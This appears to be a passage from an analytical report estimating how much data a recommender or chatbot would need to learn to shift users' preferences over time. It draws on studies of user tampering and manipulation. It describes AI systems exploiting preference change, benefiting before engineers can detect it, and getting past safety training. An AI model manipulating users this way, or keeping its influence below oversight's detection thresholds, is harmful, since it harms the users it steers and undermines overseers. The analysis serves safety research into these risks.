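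All of these figures are for group averages. Identifying which individuals are changing is much harder. Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018), in *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance*, discuss growth rate reliability, the share of the variance in fitted slopes that comes from real differences between people. In the example with twenty ratings, it is 0.25/0.59, or about 0.42. Its square root, about 0.65, is the correlation between people's fitted and true slopes. After five ratings the correlation is only 0.10, so a system that tried to pick out the most changeable users after a week would do little better than chance.

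### When the outcome is yes or no

Companies often care about outcomes like whether someone still uses the app after a month. If 80% of people do, the standard deviation of this yes-or-no outcome is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. Detecting a change of one percentage point takes 15.7 × (0.4/0.01)², or about 25,000 people per group. Detecting a change of a tenth of a point takes about 2.5 million.

These numbers are much larger than 71 because the effect is much smaller relative to the noise. A slope difference of 0.36 points is almost half a standard deviation of the fitted slopes, whereas a one-point change in retention is a fortieth of a standard deviation. Effects this small are realistic. Zhu and colleagues predicted that selecting replies for retention alone would raise retention by 0.78 points on Ash, the mental health chatbot. If Ash kept 80% of its users, confirming that gain would take about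 41,000 people per group.

### Twenty-five advertising experiments

Advertisers face the same problem and have spent a lot of money on it. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. The median campaign reached more than a million people.

Lewis and Rao's typical retail campaign lasted two weeks and cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return, it had to raise purchases by 35 cents per person. Average purchases were $7, but people bought rarely and spent a lot when they did, so the standard deviation was $75. Detecting that increase requires about 720,000 people per group, according to the formula above. Lewis and Rao used a slightly different standard of proof. They calculated that an experiment with 2 million people in total would detect the effect about 95% of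 the time, while one with 200,000 would miss it 74% of the time.

Measuring how much the ads returned takes more data than establishing that they had any effect. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To tell a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), concludes that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks. An AI system would have the same difficulty refining its influence, because two policies that both change preferences usually differ less from each other than from a policy that leaves preferences alone.

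However, a learning system can adopt whichever policy has done better so far, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. With 200,000 shoppers, the group that saw the ads would spend more on average about 85% of the time, but the difference would be statistically significant only 26% of the time. When two policies differ by one point in retention, about 2,300 people per group are enough to pick the better one 80% of the time, compared with the 25,000 needed for a conventional test. A system could therefore benefit from a slow change well before its engineers could prove that the change was happening.

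An experiment with too few people to detect an effect reliably tends to overstate the effect when it does find one. In the experiment with 200,000 shoppers, the true effect is 35 cents, but a result would have to reach about 55 cents to be significant, so any significant result would overstate it. If a system tries many policies and keeps those with the most impressive results, many of the ones it keeps will have looked good only by chance.

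Old logs contain far more data than experiments, but the systems that produced them didn't choose at random what to show people. Lewis and Rao describe an ad that costs half a cent per view and brings in $30 for each extra customer, so it pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. But if the advertiser targets people whose chance of buying was already ten percentage points higher, the gap in buying rates between viewers and everyone else will be about 600 times the effect of the ad. Similarly, a recommender that shows political videos mainly to people with a growing interest in politics will seem to have caused much of that interest.

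### Why old data go stale

A system that personalises what it shows also has to estimate what each person wants now. Averaging more of a person's ratings reduces the noise, but if their preferences are changing, the older ratings reflect preferences they no longer have.

Suppose the system receives r ratings a day, each with noise of standard deviation s, and the person's preference drifts steadily by d points a day. (Here d is a speed, not a difference between groups.) If the system averages the last w days, it has rw ratings, so noise adds s²/(rw) to the expected squared error. The average describes the person as they were about w/2 days ago, and their preference has since moved by dw/2. In total,

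squared error = s²/(rw) + (dw/2)².

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the error is smallest when

w³ = 2s²/(rd²).

The best window is 31.5 days if the noise is 25 points, the drift is 0.2 points a day and there is one rating a day. The drift is close to what Kirk and colleagues measured per session, but the noise is again an assumption. With noise of 15 points, the best window is about 22 days.

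Even the best window leaves a lot of error. In the first example, the typical error is 5.5 points, while the preference moves only 6.3 points over the month. Averaging a whole year of ratings would give an error of more than 36 points, because the average would be six months out of date.

If a preference didn't change, the system could halve its error by collecting four times as many ratings. When the preference drifts, the system needs eight times as many in the same period, because it also has to shorten the window of time it draws ratings from. Waiting for more data doesn't help, since old ratings go out of date as new ones arrive. The system has to collect ratings faster or use ratings from other people whose preferences are changing in a similar way.

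A system could instead fit a line to the ratings and use its endpoint to estimate today's preference. This removes the lag if the drift is steady, but the estimate has about four times the variance of a plain average over the same window. In the example, the line would need 84 days of ratings to match the accuracy of the one-month average, and the drift may well slow down or reverse in that time.

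### Has the preference changed, or the circumstances?

So far, we have assumed that the measurements reflect preferences apart from some noise. Experimenters can nearly meet this assumption by asking people directly what they would choose, as Shi and colleagues did. Given how often their participants changed their answers, about 260 people per group would be enough to detect the difference in how far the personal and non-personal groups moved towards AI.

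A recommender trained on clicks has to infer people's preferences instead of asking about them. Suppose someone clicks on a political video only if they have time to watch it and it appeals to them. At first they have time on 40% of occasions and half of the videos appeal to them, so they click 20% of the time. A month later, they click 30% of the time. Perhaps 75% of the videos now appeal to them, or perhaps they have changed jobs and now have time on 60% of occasions. Both explanations predict the same pattern of clicks, so more click data would give a more precise estimate of the click rate but wouldn't show why it rose.

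Other behaviour can help to separate the explanations. A person with more free time should also click more on cooking and sport. But an election could make political videos more relevant for a few weeks without affecting interest in cooking, which would look like a change of taste. Comparing randomised groups controls for the election, as it does for the seasons, but not for circumstances that the policy itself changes. For example, a recommender that keeps people up late gives them more time to watch videos, and the extra clicks could easily be mistaken for a stronger interest in what it shows late at night.

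Measuring a preference can also change it. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models a person's reaction to an item as a number x between −1 and 1 that measures how well the item matches the person's tastes. Each recommendation moves those tastes towards an item the person likes or away from one they dislike, and a stronger reaction moves them further. If the system keeps recommending the same item, the quantity 1/x² − 1 shrinks by a factor of (1 + η)² each time, where η measures how impressionable the person is. When η is 0.1, someone whose reaction starts at 0.5 reaches 0.83 after ten recommendations. A system that averaged those reactions to estimate the person's original interest would overestimate it, because the recommendations themselves increased that interest.

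Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which a system can still work out a person's initial preferences from their reactions. They assume that tastes change by a particular rule and that nothing else in the person's life affects the reactions, so the ambiguity between time and taste never arises. With real users, a system would have to make assumptions about how tastes change and what else affects reactions.

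The system may not need to know why people click more to exploit the change, though. Its reward is the same whether they click because they have come to love political videos or because they are awake at midnight, so it only needs to learn that its earlier actions led to more clicks. Knowing the reason would help it predict how long the effect will last and whether the same approach will work on other people, but it can increase its reward without representing the change as a change of preference. An auditor who wants to know whether people's preferences have changed does need to know the reason, and would have to ask the users.

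## Tracing a distant outcome back to one action

To exploit a slow change in people, a system has to learn which of its earlier actions led to it, a problem called credit assignment. This usually takes far more data than detecting the change, because each action contributes only a small part of the effect while the noise is just as large.

In Kirk and colleagues' chatbot experiment, detecting the 5.83-point difference in interest in AI companionship between the warm and cold groups takes about 310 people per group. If each of the twenty conversations contributed equally, one conversation would account for about 0.3 points, and detecting its contribution would take 20², or 400, times as many people, about 125,000 per group. If each conversation contained ten replies that also contributed equally, detecting the contribution of one reply would take about 12.5 million people per group.

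The number of candidate actions matters much less than the size of each one's effect. Suppose a policy consists of a thousand actions and only one changes the outcome. An experimenter can give each person a random half of the actions and then, for each action, compare the people who got it with those who didn't. The same participants serve for all thousand comparisons. To limit false alarms across that many comparisons, the experimenter has to raise the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.06, but this only triples the number of people needed. If all thousand actions contribute equally instead, each has a thousandth of the total effect, and detecting any one of them takes at least a million times as many people.

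Credit assignment takes fairly little data when one action causes most of the outcome, and a great deal when many actions each contribute a little. Slow changes in preference probably come from many small nudges more often than from a single decisive one, so tracing them back to individual actions would take a lot of data.

### What counts as an action's contribution

Designers need to define an action's contribution before a system can measure it. In the story of the Spotify listener with a sixty-day podcast habit, Maystre and colleagues ask whether the credit belongs to the recommendation that first led to the show, to the later reminders or to a personalised playlist that came before either. The first recommendation may be valuable only if the app keeps bringing the show up, which depends on decisions the system has yet to make.

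Reinforcement learning assigns credit to an action using the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward from now on if the system takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual policy. The credit for recommending podcast A instead of podcast B is Q(s, A) − Q(s, B). If the usual policy tends to remind people about shows they have tried, the Q-value includes the benefit of those reminders.

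Maystre and colleagues consider a system that follows a new policy on a small fraction β of occasions and its usual policy otherwise. They show that the credits for the changed choices, when defined in this way, add up to the true change in long-term reward, apart from an error proportional to β². The error arises because changing one choice can alter the situations in which the system makes later ones.

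The definition also suggests how to measure credit. If the usual policy is partly random, the system will sometimes show different items to people in the same state, and it can compare what happens to them afterwards. This comparison is difficult because many other things also affect what happens to them.

### Two ways to estimate the value of an item

Maystre and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simplified recommender. Users see L recommendations a day and stay with the service for an average of E[T] days. The system chooses an item for one slot, such as the banner at the top of the home screen, for a group of similar users. It normally shows a default item there, but on a small proportion ε of days it tries something else. The reward is the total time users spend on everything the system recommends, in that slot or elsewhere.

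All the items are equally good except one, which adds an average of Δ to the user's immediate reaction when it appears in the slot. Reactions also vary randomly and independently, with variance σ².

The direct estimate of an item's value uses every time a user in the group saw the item in the slot. For each time, it adds up all the reward the user generates from that day until they leave, then averages these totals. This requires no theory of how a recommendation affects later behaviour, because any effect will eventually show up in the total. The short-sighted estimate averages only the immediate reactions to the item.

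The direct estimate is very noisy because it is so general. The variances of independent quantities add, so the total of N reactions has a variance of Nσ² and a standard deviation of √N × σ. With 1,800 reactions, the standard deviation is about 42 times that of a single reaction, while the better item still adds only Δ to the total.

### Lemma 3

Lemma 3 of the Spotify paper turns this into a comparison of how much data the two methods need. Suppose the group contains n users, and the system wants to estimate the difference in value between the better item and one of the others that it rarely shows. When n is large and ε is small, the variance of the short-sighted estimate is

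2σ²/(ε × E[T] × n),

and the variance of the direct estimate is at least about

2Lσ²/(ε × n).

The first expression comes from averaging users' reactions to each item. Each user sees a given item in the slot about ε × E[T] times, so the system has ε × E[T] × n reactions to it. Averaging them divides the variance of a single reaction, σ², by that number. The factor of 2 appears because the system compares two items, each with its own error.

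The direct estimate averages over the same number of occasions, but each observation is the total of the user's reactions to L recommendations a day for the rest of their stay. In this model users are equally likely to leave on any day, so those still there have E[T] days left on average, however long they have already stayed. Each total therefore has a variance of at least L × E[T] × σ². Substituting this for σ² in the first expression cancels E[T] and gives the second.

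The ratio of the two variances is L × E[T], the average number of recommendations a user sees in their time with the service. Since both variances are inversely proportional to n, the direct method needs at least L × E[T] times as many users to be equally precise. With 30 recommendations a day for 60 days, it needs at least 1,800 times as many.

The exact factor depends on some details of the model. For example, if every user stayed for exactly 60 days, the average time remaining would be 30.5 days and the factor would be 915.

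Shorter horizons require much less data. If a system makes one recommendation per step and discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step, the same reasoning gives a ratio of 1/(1 − γ²). The ratio is about 1.2 for the news recommender that Maystre and colleagues cite, which has a discount factor of 0.4, and about 5.3 for the shopping feed, which has a factor of 0.9. Those systems could estimate their discounted rewards directly with little extra data, but their success is poor evidence that the same method would work over two months.

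### Checking the number of users

In their worked example, Maystre and colleagues set σ² to 1, Δ to 0.1 and ε to 0.02, with five items to choose from. They write that the short-sighted method succeeds with high probability when there are about 30,000 users, and that the direct method would need more than 50 million.

Their own formula gives much smaller numbers. The probability of correctly ranking the better item above another one is approximately

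Φ(Δ√n/s),

where s² is 2σ²/(ε × E[T]) for the short-sighted method, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. (The caption in the paper has the inverse of Φ, which must be a slip because the inverse doesn't give a probability.) For a 95% chance of success, Δ√n/s has to equal 1.645. With the stated values, s² is about 1.67, so n is about 450. Multiplying by 1,800 gives about 810,000 for the direct method.

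A stricter definition of "high probability" can't explain the gap, because by this formula the short-sighted method would be practically certain to succeed with 30,000 users. The paper also treats exploration inconsistently, which explains only part of the gap. In the example, the system explores on 2% of days by picking one of the five items at random, so each item appears through exploration on 0.4% of days, but the proof uses 2% for each item. Using 0.4% multiplies both requirements by five.

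The published figures are close to what one gets by forgetting to divide by E[T], which is 60:

| Calculation | Users needed, short-sighted | Users needed, direct |
|---|---|---|
| Figures given by Maystre and colleagues | About 30,000 | Over 50 million |
| Formula, each item shown on 2% of days | 450 | 810,000 |
| Formula, exploration split over five items | 2,300 | 4.1 million |
| Formula without the division by E[T] | 27,000 | 49 million |

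That may be what happened, but it is only a guess.

A service with 300 million users could divide them into about 370 groups of 810,000 and learn something different about each, but it could make only six groups of 50 million.

The factor of 1,800 is more reliable than any of these totals because it doesn't depend on Δ, σ or ε and follows from a short argument that anyone can check. The revision that Maystre and colleagues posted in July 2024 supports the same conclusion. It plots the uncertainty of four estimates against sample size, and the estimate based on all of a user's long-term activity is so uncertain that the uncertainty in the other three is negligible by comparison.

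### What the example leaves out

In the example, the better item gets a better reaction immediately and has no later effect, so both methods eventually reach the correct answer, and the short-sighted one reaches it sooner. If a recommendation changed how someone behaved weeks later, the short-sighted method would give the wrong answer no matter how much data it had.

A delayed effect could also be easier for the direct method to detect, because it would accumulate. If the total effect over a user's stay is k times the immediate one, detecting it takes 1,800/k² times as many users as detecting the immediate effect. The factor falls to 18 when k is 10, and to about 1 when k is 42. A recommendation that starts a daily habit might have an effect that large, but one slightly flattering reply from a chatbot probably doesn't.

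The assumption of independent noise makes the direct method look better than it is. If two reactions by the same user have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of a total of N reactions is

Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With 1,800 reactions, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by 19. Differences in how long people stay can increase the variance as much, because someone who stays for a year produces more reward than someone who leaves after a week, whatever the banner showed them. The proof of Lemma 3 leaves out this source of variance, which is partly why the lemma gives only a minimum for the direct method. If the average reaction were a tenth of its standard deviation, including this source would raise the factor from 1,800 to about 34,000.

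A system can remove some of this extra noise by subtracting a prediction based on the user's past behaviour, which accounts for lasting differences between heavy and light users. It can also count reward over a fixed period instead of the user's whole time on the service. It can't predict that someone will change jobs or fall ill during that period, so noise from such events remains.

These complications may partly explain why, in Spotify's offline experiments, the team's specialised method reduced the data required by far more than 1,800 times in the best case. But the method also drew on extra data about how people used the app, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

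Finally, the example concerns single actions. The Q-value measures what happens if the system departs from its usual policy once and then goes back to it. If a political video affects someone's views only as the twentieth in a series, showing it once will appear to have no effect unless the usual policy shows the other nineteen.

### Changing a whole policy for each user

The direct method is inefficient because it changes one recommendation in 1,800 but records the noise from all of them. An experimenter can instead assign each user to one of two policies for their whole stay, which can change many recommendations whose effects add up.

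Suppose a user sees N recommendations in total, and the new policy improves m of them by Δ each. The difference between the two groups' average totals is mΔ, while the variance of each user's total is still Nσ². The number of users needed is therefore proportional to

Nσ²/(mΔ)².

Recording only the immediate reactions to the m changed recommendations would require a sample size proportional to σ²/(mΔ²). Counting everything requires a sample N/m times as large, so doubling the number of changed recommendations halves this ratio.

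With the values from the Spotify example, a 95% chance of picking the better policy requires the following numbers:

| Recommendations changed per user | Users per group, counting all reactions | Users per group, counting immediate reactions to the changed items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 974,000 | 541 | 1,800 |
| The banner every day (60) | 271 | 9 | 30 |
| Everything (1,800) | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | 1 |

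The last row is unrealistic, because lasting differences between people would limit how far the requirement could fall. But the general pattern explains how companies can detect the effects of a policy even when they cannot detect the effect of a single recommendation. When Spotify changed the ranking of one row of podcasts for nine weeks, it measured a 1.7% rise in users' total podcast listening.

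Comparing whole policies doesn't show which of their parts worked, a limitation Google's ad experiments had. A system can still improve by keeping whichever policy did best and trying variations on it. This avoids having to assign credit to each part, but the system needs a way to find promising policies among an enormous number of possible ones.

A middle option is for a chatbot to choose at random once per user, rather than in each interaction, whether to be warm, and keep to that choice for a month. This gives the effect time to accumulate, and the company learns the effect of one habit rather than of an entire policy. However, reinforcement learning commonly explores by adding randomness to individual actions, which puts its data needs near the first row of the table. The method of exploration could therefore change the amount of data a system needs by a factor of hundreds or thousands,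 even with the same horizon and users.

### Why some theory finds long horizons easy

Learning over a long horizon doesn't always require a lot of data. Theorists measure the data needed by sample complexity, the number of samples a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy. They often count samples in episodes, where an episode is one complete run of the problem, such as one user's sixty days. Wang (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, presented an algorithm for which the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. This disproved Jiang and Agarwal's 2018 conjecture that the number must grow at least as fast as some power of the horizon.

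This result and Lemma 3 measure success differently, which is why they seem to conflict. In Lemma 3, the requirement for the direct method grows in proportion to the length of a user's stay. Wang's result applies when the total reward over the whole horizon lies between 0 and 1, and the learner succeeds if its total is close enough to the best possible.

Suppose each of 1,800 reactions could contribute between 0 and 1 to a user's total, which is then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Improving one reaction by 0.1 would raise the rescaled total by less than 0.0001, so a learner that only had to come within 0.01 of the best total could ignore that recommendation. It could even ignore the banner for all sixty days, because improving it would add only about 0.003. Improving every recommendation would add 0.1, so the learner would have to find most of that improvement. The mild result is about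 finding a good policy for the whole period, where effects add up, while Lemma 3 is about identifying a single good action. A learner that had to get each action right would need a much smaller error, and correspondingly more episodes.

The theory also depends on strong assumptions about the environment. According to *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the mild growth holds when the number of states and actions is constant and the rules governing rewards and changes of state stay the same throughout an episode. A longer episode then provides more data, since each of its H steps is an observation of what follows from an action. If there are only a few states, the learner sees each of them repeatedly. It can learn what each action does in a single step and calculate the long-term consequences by chaining the steps together, without having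 to correlate an action with a noisy total two months later.

With people, the number of states is a serious obstacle. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that the sample complexity has to grow with the number of states and actions unless the learner can generalise across them. A recommender can't observe a person's preference state, so the safest substitute is everything it knows about the person's history, which is how Maystre and colleagues define the state in their general model. But complete histories almost never repeat. Showing one of five items each day for sixty days already gives about 9 × 10⁴¹ possible sequences, before counting how the person reacted. A longer horizon therefore means vastly more states, even though the horizon itself appears only as a logarithm in the theorem.

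Theorists handle large numbers of states by assuming that a small set of features determines how one state leads to the next. The amount of data the learner needs then depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. To use this approach, a system that influences people would need a compact description of each person that includes whatever its actions are slowly changing. Spotify's engineers designed such a description by hand, using a record of how often and how recently the listener had played each podcast. A system that had to learn a suitable description from data would first have to detect that something about its users was changing.

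Maystre and colleagues add that progress in reinforcement learning often comes from video games and robot simulators, where individual actions have large, easily detected effects. Success at a long game is therefore weak evidence that a system could learn from people over an equally long period.

### When old logs are the only data

Long horizons are harder than Lemma 3 and the mild results can suggest for a company that wants to evaluate a new policy using only its old logs. A standard method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to users whose treatment happened to resemble what the new policy would have done. Each user's weight is the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability of taking it.

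Suppose the old policy chose between two videos at random each day, and the new policy would always choose the political one. A user's weight doubles each day they get the political video and becomes zero as soon as they get the other. After ten days, about one user in a thousand has a weight above zero. After twenty days it is one in a million, and after thirty it is one in a billion, so no company has enough users to evaluate a month of the new policy this way.

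*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some additional assumptions, the variance of basic importance sampling grows at least exponentially with the horizon. One refined version weights each reward using only the actions that came before it, and another uses how often the two policies would lead to the same situation. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that over a finite horizon neither version is guaranteed to have lower variance than the basic method. They also gave conditions under which the variance of the refined versions grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially.

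The direct estimate in the Spotify example avoids exponential growth in the data needed because it changes only one action and assumes that the system then returns to its usual policy. Every user who received that action is a valid example of what follows, so the data needed grows only in proportion to the number of recommendations. Old logs can therefore be useful for learning about small departures from what a company already does, but they contain hardly any examples of a month-long strategy that nobody has tried.

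## Finding a strategy that takes many steps

Old logs contain few month-long strategies, so a system usually has to try one before it can learn it. If only the complete sequence earns a reward, random search becomes hopeless beyond about ten steps. If each step earns part of the reward, the system can improve one step at a time and needs far less data.

### All-or-nothing and gradual effects

Suppose a system chooses among five options at each step, and exactly one sequence of ten choices changes people's preferences. There are 5¹⁰ possible sequences, so a random trial succeeds about once in 10 million. With twenty steps, it succeeds about once in 100 trillion. If a service with 300 million users tried a random sequence on each user, at one step per day, about 30 people would get the right ten-step sequence within ten days. Finding the right twenty-step sequence this way would take about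 17,000 years on average.

Noise makes the search even harder, because a single success could be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found a difference in interest in AI companionship between warm and cold chatbots, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 310 people per group. Testing every ten-step sequence on 310 people each would take 3 billion people.

Now suppose that each of the ten steps has one best option, which contributes a tenth of the same total effect whatever happens at the other steps. Detecting a tenth of the effect takes 100 times as many people, or 31,000 per option. But each person can be used to test all ten steps, so about 155,000 people are enough.

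| Steps | Possible sequences | People needed if only the full sequence works | People needed if every step contributes equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 970,000 | 39,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 3 billion | 155,000 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 620,000 |

An allowance for the number of comparisons would raise both columns of people, but the gap between them would remain.

The all-or-nothing figures assume that one wrong step makes the whole attempt fail. If getting at least 15 of the 20 steps right were enough, about one random trial in 5.5 million would succeed. A system can also search simple strategies first, since only five sequences repeat one option for all 20 steps, and about 14,000 switch options at most twice. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* describes a related method called advantage amplification, in which the system repeats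 an action for several steps so that its small effects add up to a measurable one.

The gradual case is easy partly because the contributions add up. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that see a reward only at the end of a sequence. With other things equal, the data their algorithm needs grow at most with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the steps multiplies the requirement by at most about eight. The requirement also depends on how much overlap there is between the situations that different policies lead to. If every history counts as a new situation, there may be hardly any overlap, and the requirement can grow exponentially. It is much smaller if only the number of times a person has seen each option matters, because twenty choices among five options can produce only about 10,600 different tallies.

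Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which the reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d features. The number of samples a learner needs grows roughly as d² if it sees a reward after each step, but exponentially if it sees only the final reward. This is a worst case, but it shows how much a system could gain from observing people's reactions along the way instead of only checking at the end whether they still subscribe.

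### Which case describes people

The changes researchers have measured in people look mostly gradual. At Google, users' willingness to click changed fastest at the beginning and then levelled off, so even the first few exposures had some effect. Kirk and colleagues' participants changed their ratings by fractions of a point per session. In both cases, people got the same kind of treatment throughout, so the effect didn't depend on a particular order of steps. A system could have found either effect by trying a few constant policies for long enough.

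*PRISM-X* (2026) also reports gradual influence within single conversations. When a chatbot was more relationship-seeking, people became slightly more so (a coefficient of 0.074), and the chatbot in turn responded to them (0.139). Multiplying the two coefficients suggests that only about 1% of a change comes back after one round trip, so the chatbot and the person escalate each other only weakly.

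Researchers tend to test constant treatments, though, and such experiments can't reveal a strategy whose steps work only in a particular order. Individuals may also change their minds suddenly, each after a different number of steps, even when the average changes smoothly. These sudden changes would hardly slow down a system that learns from many people. If some people change after three steps and others after twenty, the first three steps already raise the average reward, so the system can learn those steps and then add to them.

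A more serious difficulty is that reward may fall before it rises, even when preferences change gradually. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the system loses 100 points on the first piece of conspiracy content, and its total becomes positive only with the third. Showing fewer ads reduces Google's revenue immediately and increases it later, as people become more willing to click. A system that abandons any change with an early loss would miss both opportunities. How long the loss lasts may therefore matter more for the search than how long the whole strategy takes. The loss is easy to get past in Bob's case, because a system that chooses at random between conspiracy content and doing nothing will show him the content three times in a row on one trial in eight.

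### Learning when preferences adapt

*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) examines how well a recommender can do when people's preferences depend on their earlier choices. In each round, the recommender shows a person a menu of items, and the person picks one with a probability that depends on their current preferences. Those preferences depend on the person's memory, which in this model is the share of past choices that went to each item. The recommender doesn't know at first how memory affects preferences. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with some benchmark, and it learns successfully if its average regret per round falls towards zero.

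No algorithm can match the most ambitious benchmarks, even if it knows exactly how the person's preferences change. In one example, the recommender must make an early commitment it can't reverse to get the best long-run result, but the rewards for different items may change afterwards. More data about the person wouldn't help, because the recommender would need to know those future rewards.

The recommender can learn efficiently under two conditions. First, it must aim only for varied patterns of choice that it could produce whatever the person's history. Second, it must be able to work out the person's preferences after any history from their behaviour after a few similar histories. The second condition holds if, for example, preferences are a fairly simple polynomial function of history.

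Without the second condition, the number of rounds can grow exponentially. In this model, memory is an average over all the person's past choices, so it takes longer to shift as the history grows. Suppose the recommender has to observe a person after forty very different histories, and moving between any two means raising some item's share of past choices by at least 50 percentage points. It would need about 7 million rounds with that person, even if it could dictate every choice. Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for varied recommendations, since a recommender that lets people go far down a "rabbit hole" may find it hard to draw them back.

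*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) models a person whose memory of older choices fades. If it fades slowly, the recommender can learn about any preferences that vary smoothly with memory, because each estimate stays accurate for a while. The recommender can do much better if the person's liking for an item is also never too far from that item's share of their remembered choices. It can then lead the person to almost any pattern of choices, and may be able to get them to pick the most rewarding item in nearly every round.

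Even when people's preferences depend only on their last few choices, a recommender can need an impractical amount of data to find a good strategy. Agarwal and Brown construct hypothetical people whose preferences depend so irregularly on those choices that knowing the best menu after one recent history doesn't help predict the best menu after another. With 100 items and a memory of five choices, there are 10 billion possible histories, and the recommender has to learn about each one separately. More computing power doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. The problem disappears if preferences track familiarity and rewards don't change too often.

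So it matters a great deal whether people prefer what is more familiar to them. Models of preference commonly assume that they do. Shi and colleagues' results fit this assumption, since people who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT became more likely to choose AI for those topics. Kirk and colleagues' results fit it only partly, because the cold chatbot became more engaging with use but the warm one became less engaging.

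Even the favourable results are weaker than the word "efficient" suggests. In the best cases, average regret falls with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The bound for preferences that track familiarity also grows with the fourth power of the number of items, so with only ten items it guarantees nothing until after at least 10¹⁶ rounds. Real learners may do far better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't show that a system could learn to steer one person within that person's lifetime.

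### Two simulated recommenders

The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans' experiment on user tampering had a much easier task. It made 30 recommendations to one of five simulated users, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and got one point per click. The "strong left" user, for example, initially had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the others. Showing left-wing or right-wing users an article from the opposing side raised their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

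The recommender used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-term reward of every action in every state and updates it after each step. It learned to use about the first quarter of its recommendations to identify a user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed opposing articles, and in the second half it showed articles the user agreed with. The opposing articles earned few clicks themselves, so the recommender was exploiting their effect on users' tastes, not changing those tastes as a side effect. It left the centrist user's tastes alone because it had no way to change them, and it applied the same strategy to simulated users that were not in its training.

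Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender several times and got much the same policy each time. A crude alternative that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. The recommender therefore learned to exploit a change in preferences even though this earned little more reward than a simpler rule.

The paper tests the policy on 10,000 episodes per user but doesn't report how many episodes the training took. The size of the Q-learning table gives a rough idea. The state records how many articles from each source the user has seen and clicked on, so there are about 1.6 million possible states. With three actions in each state, the table has about 4.9 million entries, and updating every entry once would take more than 160,000 episodes. The recommender could find a good policy without visiting every entry, but Q-learning guarantees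 the best policy only if it visits each one many times.

These simulated users also made the effect very easy to detect. If eight opposing articles bring the strong left user up to the 75% maximum, the strategy earns about 17 clicks, compared with 12 for showing left-wing articles throughout. Chance typically moves the total by only two or three clicks, so about four episodes per policy would be enough to detect the difference. By comparison, detecting how a month with a warm instead of a cold chatbot affects interest in AI companionship takes about 310 people per group. Unlike those people, the simulated users had no bad days, never left and changed only in response to the recommender.

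The users in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* are somewhat more realistic because articles can both attract and repel them, and they may leave if they don't like what they see. A recommender rewarded for every click stopped improving after 150,000 training iterations and changed beliefs only slightly. Another was rewarded only for clicks on extreme articles, so it had to change most users' beliefs to do well. It trained for 1,000,000 episodes and still lost nearly half of the centrist users.

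The thesis reports iterations in one case and episodes in the other, so we can't conclude that changing beliefs took seven times as much data. But each user could stay for up to 500 recommendations, so a million episodes may have involved hundreds of millions of recommendations. A large company has that much data, but its users don't all follow one simple rule, and their lives would also change for other reasons while the recommender learned from them.

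### What a language model already knows

Both of these recommenders started with no information about people or politics. A language model has already learned a lot about habits and persuasion from human writing, which can greatly reduce the number of strategies it has to try.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, describe the benefit in terms of coverage. For each possible response, they divide the best policy's probability of giving it by the original model's. The largest of these ratios, the coverage coefficient, is roughly the number of responses one would have to draw from the original model to get a very good one.

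The same reasoning applies to a sequence of steps. If a model picks the right option out of five half the time at each step, instead of a fifth of the time, a ten-step trial succeeds about once in 1,000 tries instead of once in 10 million. If it picks the right option 80% of the time, even a twenty-step trial succeeds about once in 87 tries.

Training methods that rely on chance to produce good responses can need an amount of data proportional to the coverage coefficient. Methods that deliberately explore can learn from far fewer rewards. But in the setting that Foster and colleagues analyse, even they generally have to generate a number of responses that grows with the coefficient, so they need a lot of computation when coverage is poor. A model's existing knowledge isn't strictly necessary for learning from little data, but it may be necessary for doing so with a reasonable amount of computation.

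If a system started with good enough candidate strategies, it would only have to choose among them. Suppose a language model proposes 50 policies for a month of conversations, and one of them has as large an effect as warmth had on interest in AI companionship. Comparing all 50 with the usual policy, while correcting for the number of comparisons, would take about 680 people per group, or about 35,000 in total. Spotify's team saved data in a similar way by guessing that recommendations matter because they start habits.

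This assumes that one of the 50 proposals is right. People have written a lot about persuasion in general, but perhaps nothing about what keeps a particular kind of user returning to a particular chatbot for months. Safety training also makes a model less likely to try some strategies, though this was a weak obstacle in the best-known experiment.

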